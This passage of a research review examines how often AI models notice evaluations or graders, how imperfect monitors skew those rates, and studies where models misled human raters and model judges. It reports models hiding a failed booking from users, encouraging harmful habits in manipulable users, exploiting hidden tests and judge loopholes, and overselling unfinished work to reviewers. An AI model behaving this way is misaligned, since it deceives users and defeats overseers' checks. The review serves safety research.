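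These rates also leave out remarks about checks that are part of the task, since those don't count as metagaming. Repositories often contain their own tests, so remarks that the tests cover too little could be much more common than 0.01% in deployed coding work without appearing in OpenAI's count.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from activations as well as text. As a control for its safety tests, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, with about 2,700 model turns. The activation verbalizer's descriptions indicated evaluation awareness in seven turns, or about 0.3%. The model didn't express it in writing in any of them.

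These counts are too small to support fine comparisons. If the turns were independent, seven in 2,700 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.5%. If Claude wrote such remarks in 0.03% of turns, the rate OpenAI found for metagaming in ChatGPT, a sample this size would contain none about 44% of the time. Anthropic adds that real work with higher stakes might produce more suspicion of a test than ordinary coding does.

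For Mythos 5, Anthropic found little grader awareness in internal coding transcripts but gave no exact rate. It then made some training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The model's reward fell, as did presentation habits such as announcing that it had followed instructions, but grader awareness fell only modestly.

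The model may have recognised these tasks by something the edits didn't change, such as the kind of work requested. If so, real users' requests that resemble training tasks could produce more grader awareness than the deployment average suggests. In the experiment, the habits also became less common while most of the awareness remained, so they depend on more than grader awareness.

### Simulated use and tests

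OpenAI replayed past conversations to estimate how Astra would behave in deployment, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models wrote a new last turn for 54,218 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff, while another model simulated their tools' responses. OpenAI found written evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's attempts and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

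Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks, so the difference between them is good evidence that Astra writes more often than Sol that it might be in a test. The difference from the original traffic is harder to interpret because both the models and the tools changed. Astra may sometimes have noticed that its tools were simulated. When a judging model was asked which of two attempts was real, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to, but below, the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

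OpenAI also reports that rates of metagaming were almost identical in production and in simulation. This fits poorly with the evaluation-awareness figures, since metagaming is supposed to be the broader category. The two measurements may have used different models or monitors, and OpenAI doesn't reconcile them.

OpenAI later repeated the exercise with 50,319 tasks and a third model, GPT-6 Sol. The rate of evaluation awareness was 8.83% for Astra, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the first result doesn't seem to be a fluke.

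Rates are much higher in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research tested Astra in six environments designed to reveal strategic deception or sabotage. Astra wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness and there was so little time for testing.

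The same evaluator can get quite different rates from similar models. When Apollo compared GPT-5.5 with Astra at the same reasoning effort, the rates were 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra. In Apollo's earlier tests for the GPT-5.6 card, a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 mentioned an alignment evaluation in 43% of samples. The two GPT-5.5 figures may differ because of the tests, the checkpoint or the reasoning effort, so a change of this size between two system cards doesn't by itself show that a model has changed.

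Metagaming was also far more common in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests than in simulated Codex use. The test gives the model very hard hacking problems and plants a second, unauthorised target nearby to see whether the model attacks it. OpenAI shows the rate only in a chart, but the essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* puts it at 50% or more for Astra.

According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning in this test was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model can wonder about that without any idea of what the grader fails to check. The essay argues that Astra was probably aware of the test in other attempts too and may have decided not to write this down. Astra was plausibly aware more often than it wrote, but it may not have decided to hide this. It also writes shorter traces than Sol and more often leaves them nearly empty, which would leave out some remarks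 without any such decision.

### Which developers' models?

Most of these measurements come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't show that their models are unusual. A developer's models can appear in such a list only if someone reads their traces or activations and publishes a rate, so developers that publish more about their models will seem to have more of the problem.

Rates also vary between models from the same company, and the ranking can depend on the measurement. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more written evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, though Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

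Outsiders can measure evaluation awareness in open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score it from 0 to 100 in reasoning models' answers to factual questions. The models came from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. About 97% of the Qwen answers scored 0. The other 3% includes any answer with even a faint sign of awareness, so few answers can have been explicit about it.

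But the judge saw only final answers, and a factual question gives a model little reason to think about tests. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether Qwen models notice weak graders in coding tasks. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 32B could exploit about 35% of unfamiliar weak graders when asked to. That finding is more relevant, but it measures ability, not how often the model thinks about graders unprompted.

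The evidence on Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi is also indirect, because it does not show how often the models note that a grader will not check their work. Ren and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took shortcuts on science problems, and Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in Kimi K2.5.

### What the rates count

The table lists the deployment rates beside some figures from training and testing. "Written" awareness appears in the model's text, while "unwritten" awareness appears only in its activations.

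| Model | Setting | Rate | Unit counted | What was counted | Method of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent OpenAI models | Staff use of Codex | 0.01% | Conversations | Written metagaming | Flags confirmed by hand |
| Recent OpenAI models | ChatGPT | 0.03% | Turns | Written metagaming | Flags confirmed by hand |
| Several models | Staff use of Codex | 0.76% | Attempts | Written evaluation awareness | Analysis of traces |
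| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex use | 2.8% | Attempts | Written evaluation awareness | Analysis of traces |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex use | 9.6% | Attempts | Written evaluation awareness | Analysis of traces |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests | 41.1% | Samples | Written evaluation awareness | Analysis of traces |
| Released o3 | Log falsification | 2.7% | Attempts | Written metagaming | Model reading traces |
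| Released o3 | Impossible coding task | 58.3% | Attempts | Written metagaming | Model reading traces |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use of Claude Code | 0.3% | Turns | Unwritten evaluation awareness | Activation verbalizer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Automated safety audits | 7.6% | Turns | Written or unwritten evaluation awareness | Verbalizer and model reading responses |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Training | About 5% | Episodes | Unwritten grader awareness | Activations |
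| Qwen3 | Factual questions | About 3% | Final answers | Any sign of evaluation awareness | Model scoring answers |

The table has no row for Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. A missing row is not a rate of zero.

The two rows for simulated Codex use are the easiest to compare because they differ only in the model. The two o3 rows are also comparable and show how much the task matters, since o3 metagamed about 20 times as often on an impossible coding task as in the log-falsification test.

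The two Mythos Preview rows allow a rougher comparison between real use and audits. Anthropic removed audits that openly mentioned evaluation, and the 7.6% excludes another 9.4% of turns with ambiguous signs. Either choice could change the gap, but probably not enough to eliminate it.

The measured rate can depend as much on the unit counted as on the model. In the same audits, Anthropic found at least some unwritten awareness in 7.6% of turns, 28.7% of conversation branches (the separate conversations that an auditor starts or rewinds to), and a majority of complete investigations, each made up of several branches. All three descriptions are correct, so a writer's choice among them can make the same awareness sound rare or common.

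Different methods can also give different results on the same transcripts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared verbalizer descriptions, probes and the model's own later estimate, when asked, of how likely it was that the conversation was an evaluation. The three measures correlated only weakly. On audits built from real Claude Code sessions, the probes detected about as much evaluation awareness as in genuine use, while the other two measures detected markedly more. Anthropic suggests the methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

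The first and third rows look contradictory. Both cover staff use of Codex, but the rate of evaluation awareness is 76 times the rate of metagaming, even though metagaming is the broader category. The samples come from different times and probably different models, which could explain part of the gap. OpenAI also confirmed the metagaming cases by hand, and doesn't mention doing so for the evaluation awareness cases.

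None of the rows is limited to remarks in which a model identifies something its grader can't check. The row for Opus 4.8 comes closest, but it would also include mere awareness that a grader exists.

### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

A monitor makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other episodes that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true rate, the monitor should flag

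flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the real cases it catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a monitor flags 1% of episodes, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%, the estimated true rate is 0.005 / 0.595, or 0.84%. In 100,000 episodes, about 840 would be real cases, and the monitor would catch 504 of them. It would also flag 496 of the other episodes, so almost half of its 1,000 flags would be wrong.

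If the specificity is 99%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 1,000 flags. If it is 99.9%, the estimate rises to 1.5%. A specificity below 99% gives a negative estimate, which means that the assumed specificity is too low for these data or that chance has affected the sample. We therefore need to know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell whether a flagged rate of 1% is too high, too low or made up entirely of false alarms.

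The rates for deployed use are lower still. At a specificity of 99.74%, false alarms alone would be enough to account for all seven flagged Claude Code turns. False alarms have much less effect on high rates, where missed cases matter more. If the analysis of Codex traces had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.3%, correcting for those errors would lower the rate for the original traffic from 0.76% to about 0.1% and raise Astra's from 9.6% to about 15%.

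These error rates are hypothetical. The Astra card reports how well monitors detect other behaviour from the model's traces, but it combines sensitivity and specificity into a single score, and the correction requires separate values for each. A monitor's accuracy at detecting reward hacking may also differ from its accuracy at detecting remarks about graders.

A monitor's sensitivity can also differ between models. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more explicitly described bypassing the constraint. If models also differ in how plainly they write about graders, the same monitor will miss more remarks from the vaguer model, making its flagged rate misleadingly low in comparisons.

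The correction also depends on whether p measures the rate of remarks or the rate of awareness. If a model writes a remark in half of the episodes where it is aware of its grader, and the monitor catches 60% of the remarks, the monitor's sensitivity to awareness is 30%. With 1% of episodes flagged and a specificity of 99.5%, the estimated rate of awareness is then 1.7%, about twice the estimated rate of remarks.

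### What manual confirmation changes

In the example with 1,000 flags, careful reviewers would confirm 504 and reject 496. The confirmed rate is therefore 0.504%, and with the false alarms gone the correction becomes

p = confirmed rate / sensitivity.

Dividing 0.504% by 0.6 gives 0.84% again. Applying the earlier formula to the confirmed rate would subtract the false alarms a second time and give an estimate below 0.01%.

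If reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed rate may be too low but not too high, apart from sampling error, because they see only what the monitor flagged. OpenAI's confirmed rate for Codex was 0.01%. The true rate would be about 0.017% if the monitor caught 60% of cases, and 0.1% if it caught 10%. Metagaming, as OpenAI defines it, would be rare in either case.

To estimate sensitivity, reviewers could read conversations that the monitor did not flag, but the behaviour is so rare that this would take a lot of reading. If the monitor caught half of all cases and the confirmed rate was 0.01%, reviewers would find about one missed case in every 10,000 unflagged conversations. They could instead test the monitor on known examples from evaluations, but a monitor that detects pages of speculation about hidden tests might still miss a passing comment in a chat.

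Checking flagged episodes with a second model is cheaper than using human reviewers, but the second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, if the first judge wrongly flags 0.5% of episodes and the second accepts a tenth of those errors, 0.05% of episodes are still false alarms. If the second judge shares the first one's misreading and accepts four fifths of the errors, the figure is 0.4%, which is more than the rate of evaluation awareness Anthropic found in Claude Code.

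## From the gaps in a test suite to what a human rater cannot check

Suppose a person instead of a program has ten minutes to rate the prime-number function. She can read the code, run it on numbers she chooses, and read the model's summary. If a model can work out that a table of the first five primes would pass a set of tests, could it also deceive her?

The table would probably not fool a human rater, because a programmer who opens the file will see the problem in seconds. The function that rejects only multiples of 2 and 3 is more likely to pass. It is wrong about a fifth of the numbers up to 10,000, so a rater who tries three of them at random will miss the fault about half the time, and one who tries only numbers below 25 will always miss it. But the model would have to guess which numbers the rater will try and how closely she will read the code.

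### Five steps to deceiving a rater on purpose

To deceive a rater deliberately, a model has to:

1. represent someone who will judge the work,
2. infer what that person can't verify,
3. know the truth itself,
4. produce a convincing falsehood, and
5. choose to do so.

In many traces, a model considers what will judge its work, such as hidden tests, a review board or another model. The evidence that models can infer what a judge will miss is patchier. o3 could read the METR scorers it described, and the remark that a review board "can't check" followed a message that had already said so. Without such information, o3's late checkpoint mostly guessed, sometimes wrongly.

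Some traces show that the model knew the truth. In one, a model wrote that its submission didn't solve the sorting problem and submitted it anyway. The closest example of a model crafting something to convince a reader is Claude Mythos Preview widening an uncertainty range to make an answer it shouldn't have had look plausible. That trace covers most of the steps, but it can't show whether a person would have believed the result.

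Choice is the hardest step to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that when a prompt sets up a deceptive role, it is unclear whether the model is trying to create a false belief or just playing the part. When asked, larger and newer models described most scenarios in one widely used deception test as unconvincing. The same doubt applies to the o3 checkpoint that lied to the review board, because it reasoned that the test called for deception.

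### What a model can find out about its rater

A model can often read a test file. If it can't, it may be able to submit an attempt and see the result, as GPT-5.6 Sol did to expose hidden tests. The tests also usually give the same result each time, so an exploit that works once will keep working until someone fixes the weakness.

A model has to infer a person's knowledge, time and attention, usually from very little information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the individual annotator who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

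In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 tests each and avoided complicated inputs. A model could learn from ordinary text that programmers test this way. But raters differ. The correlation between two people's ratings of the same programs was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so even another person doing the same task predicts a rater's ratings only moderately well.

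### Models that misled human evaluators

Wen and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at misleading people. In RLHF, a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and then grades a language model during training. The models in the study had about 7 billion parameters and are very weak by current standards.

One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The researchers trained one model with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot responses. The other task was programming. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to approximate how people had checked programs in the pilot.

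They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. The students could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
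| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14.3 percentage points across the three settings, while correctness barely improved. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

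After RLHF, some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write.

But training had rewarded programs that worked on simple inputs, and people also tried simple inputs. A program shaped by that training would tend to pass people's checks even if the model never represented a human evaluator. We can't check this explanation against the model's reasoning, because the study covers finished programs and arguments, not private reasoning traces.

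The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The RLHF model may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

### A flaw that changes what the study shows

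Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wrote the main follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to extend the original work, but while rerunning it they noticed their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

The code had cut the passages short, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all. They scored an argument from the question and the two choices, so they could reward it only for sounding right.

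Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance and the hacking did not return. The missing passage therefore accounts for the lack of learning, but some other change must have helped to remove the hacking.

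The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, but they did find that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut off. The limit on output length may also have encouraged dense programs, which would be a more mundane explanation for the poor readability. The evaluators' measured errors therefore still stand, but the critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF causes them. The critics still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

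The flaw matters for the steps above because a model usually can't know the right answer to a question about a passage it hasn't read. In most of the training examples on the question task, the model was learning to argue for an answer it couldn't check. People still found the resulting arguments more convincing. A model can therefore mislead a rater without knowing what the rater can verify, and perhaps without knowing the truth either.

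### Picking out the users who can be won over

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the user was also the rater. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist and its prompt contained notes about the user. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a "gameable" minority rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

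Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice, so it seems to have identified the raters it could win over. It also learned to target them when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, gameable users had red possessions, such as a lucky armband, and the others had blue ones. The color of an armband doesn't make anyone easier to fool, so the model could learn whom to target just from a cue that accompanied the reward.

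The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad, which they had not used in training. Its first explanations were shallow, so they had to press it hard for its motives. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one trace, it misread a warning that a drug would kill the user as a warning that he would die without it. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" because the model finds a justification for whatever training rewarded.

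A few traces are more openly manipulative. In one, the model noted that the user depended on its guidance, and it planned to "further exploit" his vulnerabilities. The model is clearly representing a particular rater and writing about his weakness. But the notes had already described that weakness, and the scratchpad instructions required ever deeper motives, so the model may have invented a motive to comply.

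A travel-booking setting is closer to the case of a human rater who can't check the work, because the user can't see that the model's booking tool has failed. In training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. Before training, the model noted the error in its scratchpad and planned an apology. Afterwards, it planned a reply "without mentioning the error" because mentioning it was "not helpful".

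The model knew about the failure and decided to leave it out, but it didn't write that the user couldn't see the tool's output. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began steering users away from booking instead. The error doesn't appear in the scratchpad example from after this change.

The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But a deployed assistant that remembers its user could have similar notes, while a model scored by an anonymous annotator would not.

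### Model judges and their blind spots

Work on model judges has grown a great deal since then. Developers use them where tests can't settle whether an answer is good, often with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Like a person, a model judge reads the work, and a confident tone can mislead it. But it also applies the same instructions to thousands of attempts, as a test suite does, so training can find its weaknesses by repetition.

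Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three frontier models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three models rejected.

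With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical errors were crediting a criterion when the answer met only half of it, or treating something implied as stated.

The model never saw the rubric during training, but the researchers could estimate how well it had learned the criteria by comparing the probability it assigned to rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. Under the weak judge, this measure stopped improving midway through training while the judge's scores kept rising. The later gains in score therefore don't seem to reflect a better understanding of the criteria.

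The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was almost the same for both judges. If the model had been working out which errors its judge missed most, we might expect the mix to shift towards them. The categories are broad, so a shift within a category could have gone unnoticed, but these results can be explained without assuming that the model represented its judge.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, go further and predict which flaw a model will exploit. Some judges accept a lone bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. If a model produces such a pattern in a fraction p of its responses and the judge accepts it with probability a, then N responses per training step earn an average of

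E = N × p × a

rewards from that pattern. The researchers call E its exposure. Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of them and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. Another that appears in 2% and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, so the model should exploit it first even though the judge catches it more often.

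In all 12 main runs where a model exploited its judge, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in six of them. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. The same arithmetic explains this without supposing that the model studied its judge to find a better trick. Once most responses in a group use the first pattern, only a pattern that passes more often still earns an above-average reward.

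The researchers had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them naturally. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. A model that reasoned about its judge, thinking "this judge only looks for a confident conclusion", could start producing that pattern deliberately, before chance and reward had made it common. The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and did not test for such reasoning.

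Judges can also miss an error because they haven't seen the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes errors that a judge can see only by comparing an answer with its source. Showing the judge about a tenth of the source, the part nearest the claims, provides almost all the benefit of showing the whole. The reward models in the study by Wen and colleagues didn't have even that part of the source.

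A stronger judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. In one comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

There is still little direct evidence that models reason about a judge's blind spots. Neither the o3 checkpoint's guess about a model scoring its logs nor the readings from Mythos 5 show that the model being judged correctly identified something a particular judge would miss.

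### Does modelling the evaluator still limit deception?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that any protection we had from models understanding their raters too poorly to deceive them may already be gone. It uses "evaluator modeling" as a broad term for behaviour that takes account of who is judging, and argues that once models can represent how they are being evaluated, they can also use that representation to further their goals. The traces offer some support, since models write about monitors, hidden tests and suspicious readers without anyone teaching them to. On this view, deception now depends mainly on whether a model chooses to deceive.

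There is also a theoretical reason to expect capable models to use the ability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent rewarded for matching an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes, meaning that the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will think. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will then give the answer the evaluator expects. But the theorem assumes that the agent can predict the mistakes, which is the point in dispute.

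The opposing view is that code graders are too easy a case to show that models can work out what a human rater cannot check, since a rater has no source code to read. A commenter on a Redwood Research essay claims that current models don't actively model the training process and act to get a high reward, including in unfamiliar environments. The long passages about graders in o3's traces don't refute this, because the discussion of the study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya leaves open whether the model reasons about graders as a means to some further goal.

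Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that in long projects, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often oversold unfinished work, especially when it was hard to check. Their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that a task was complete, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. The models also made excuses to AI reviewers, but responded much more readily when a human user hinted that something was missing.

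This could mean that the models know which reviewers they can put off. But training also teaches them to do what users ask, which would produce the same difference. The author suspects the cause is learned heuristics and motivated reasoning more than active planning, and hasn't seen these models tell a clear, obviously intentional lie. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't. These impressions come from one heavy user's unusually difficult tasks, and the models are no longer the newest.

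*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends varying incentives and oversight to distinguish strategic deception from behaviour that merely misleads. For the prime-number function, researchers could tell a model that its rater will read the code but can't run it, or will run it but can't read it. A model that tracks what its rater can verify might submit a subtle logical error to the rater who only reads and a lookup table to the one who only runs the code, while a model that misleads out of habit should submit much the same thing to both. The researchers would also have to check that the model knew its program was wrong. A harder version of the test would describe only the rater's job and leave the model to infer what the rater can't check.

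The case that code graders prove too little about human raters seems stronger on present evidence, because no published trace shows a model correctly identifying an unfamiliar person's blind spot and exploiting it. This is only partly reassuring, because habits learned from thousands of rewarded attempts can mislead people who share the original grader's weaknesses, as the programs that passed evaluators' own tests suggest. Working out what a rater will miss would matter most where no such habit fits, such as in a single unusual report for a specialist whose knowledge the model has to judge from a few messages.
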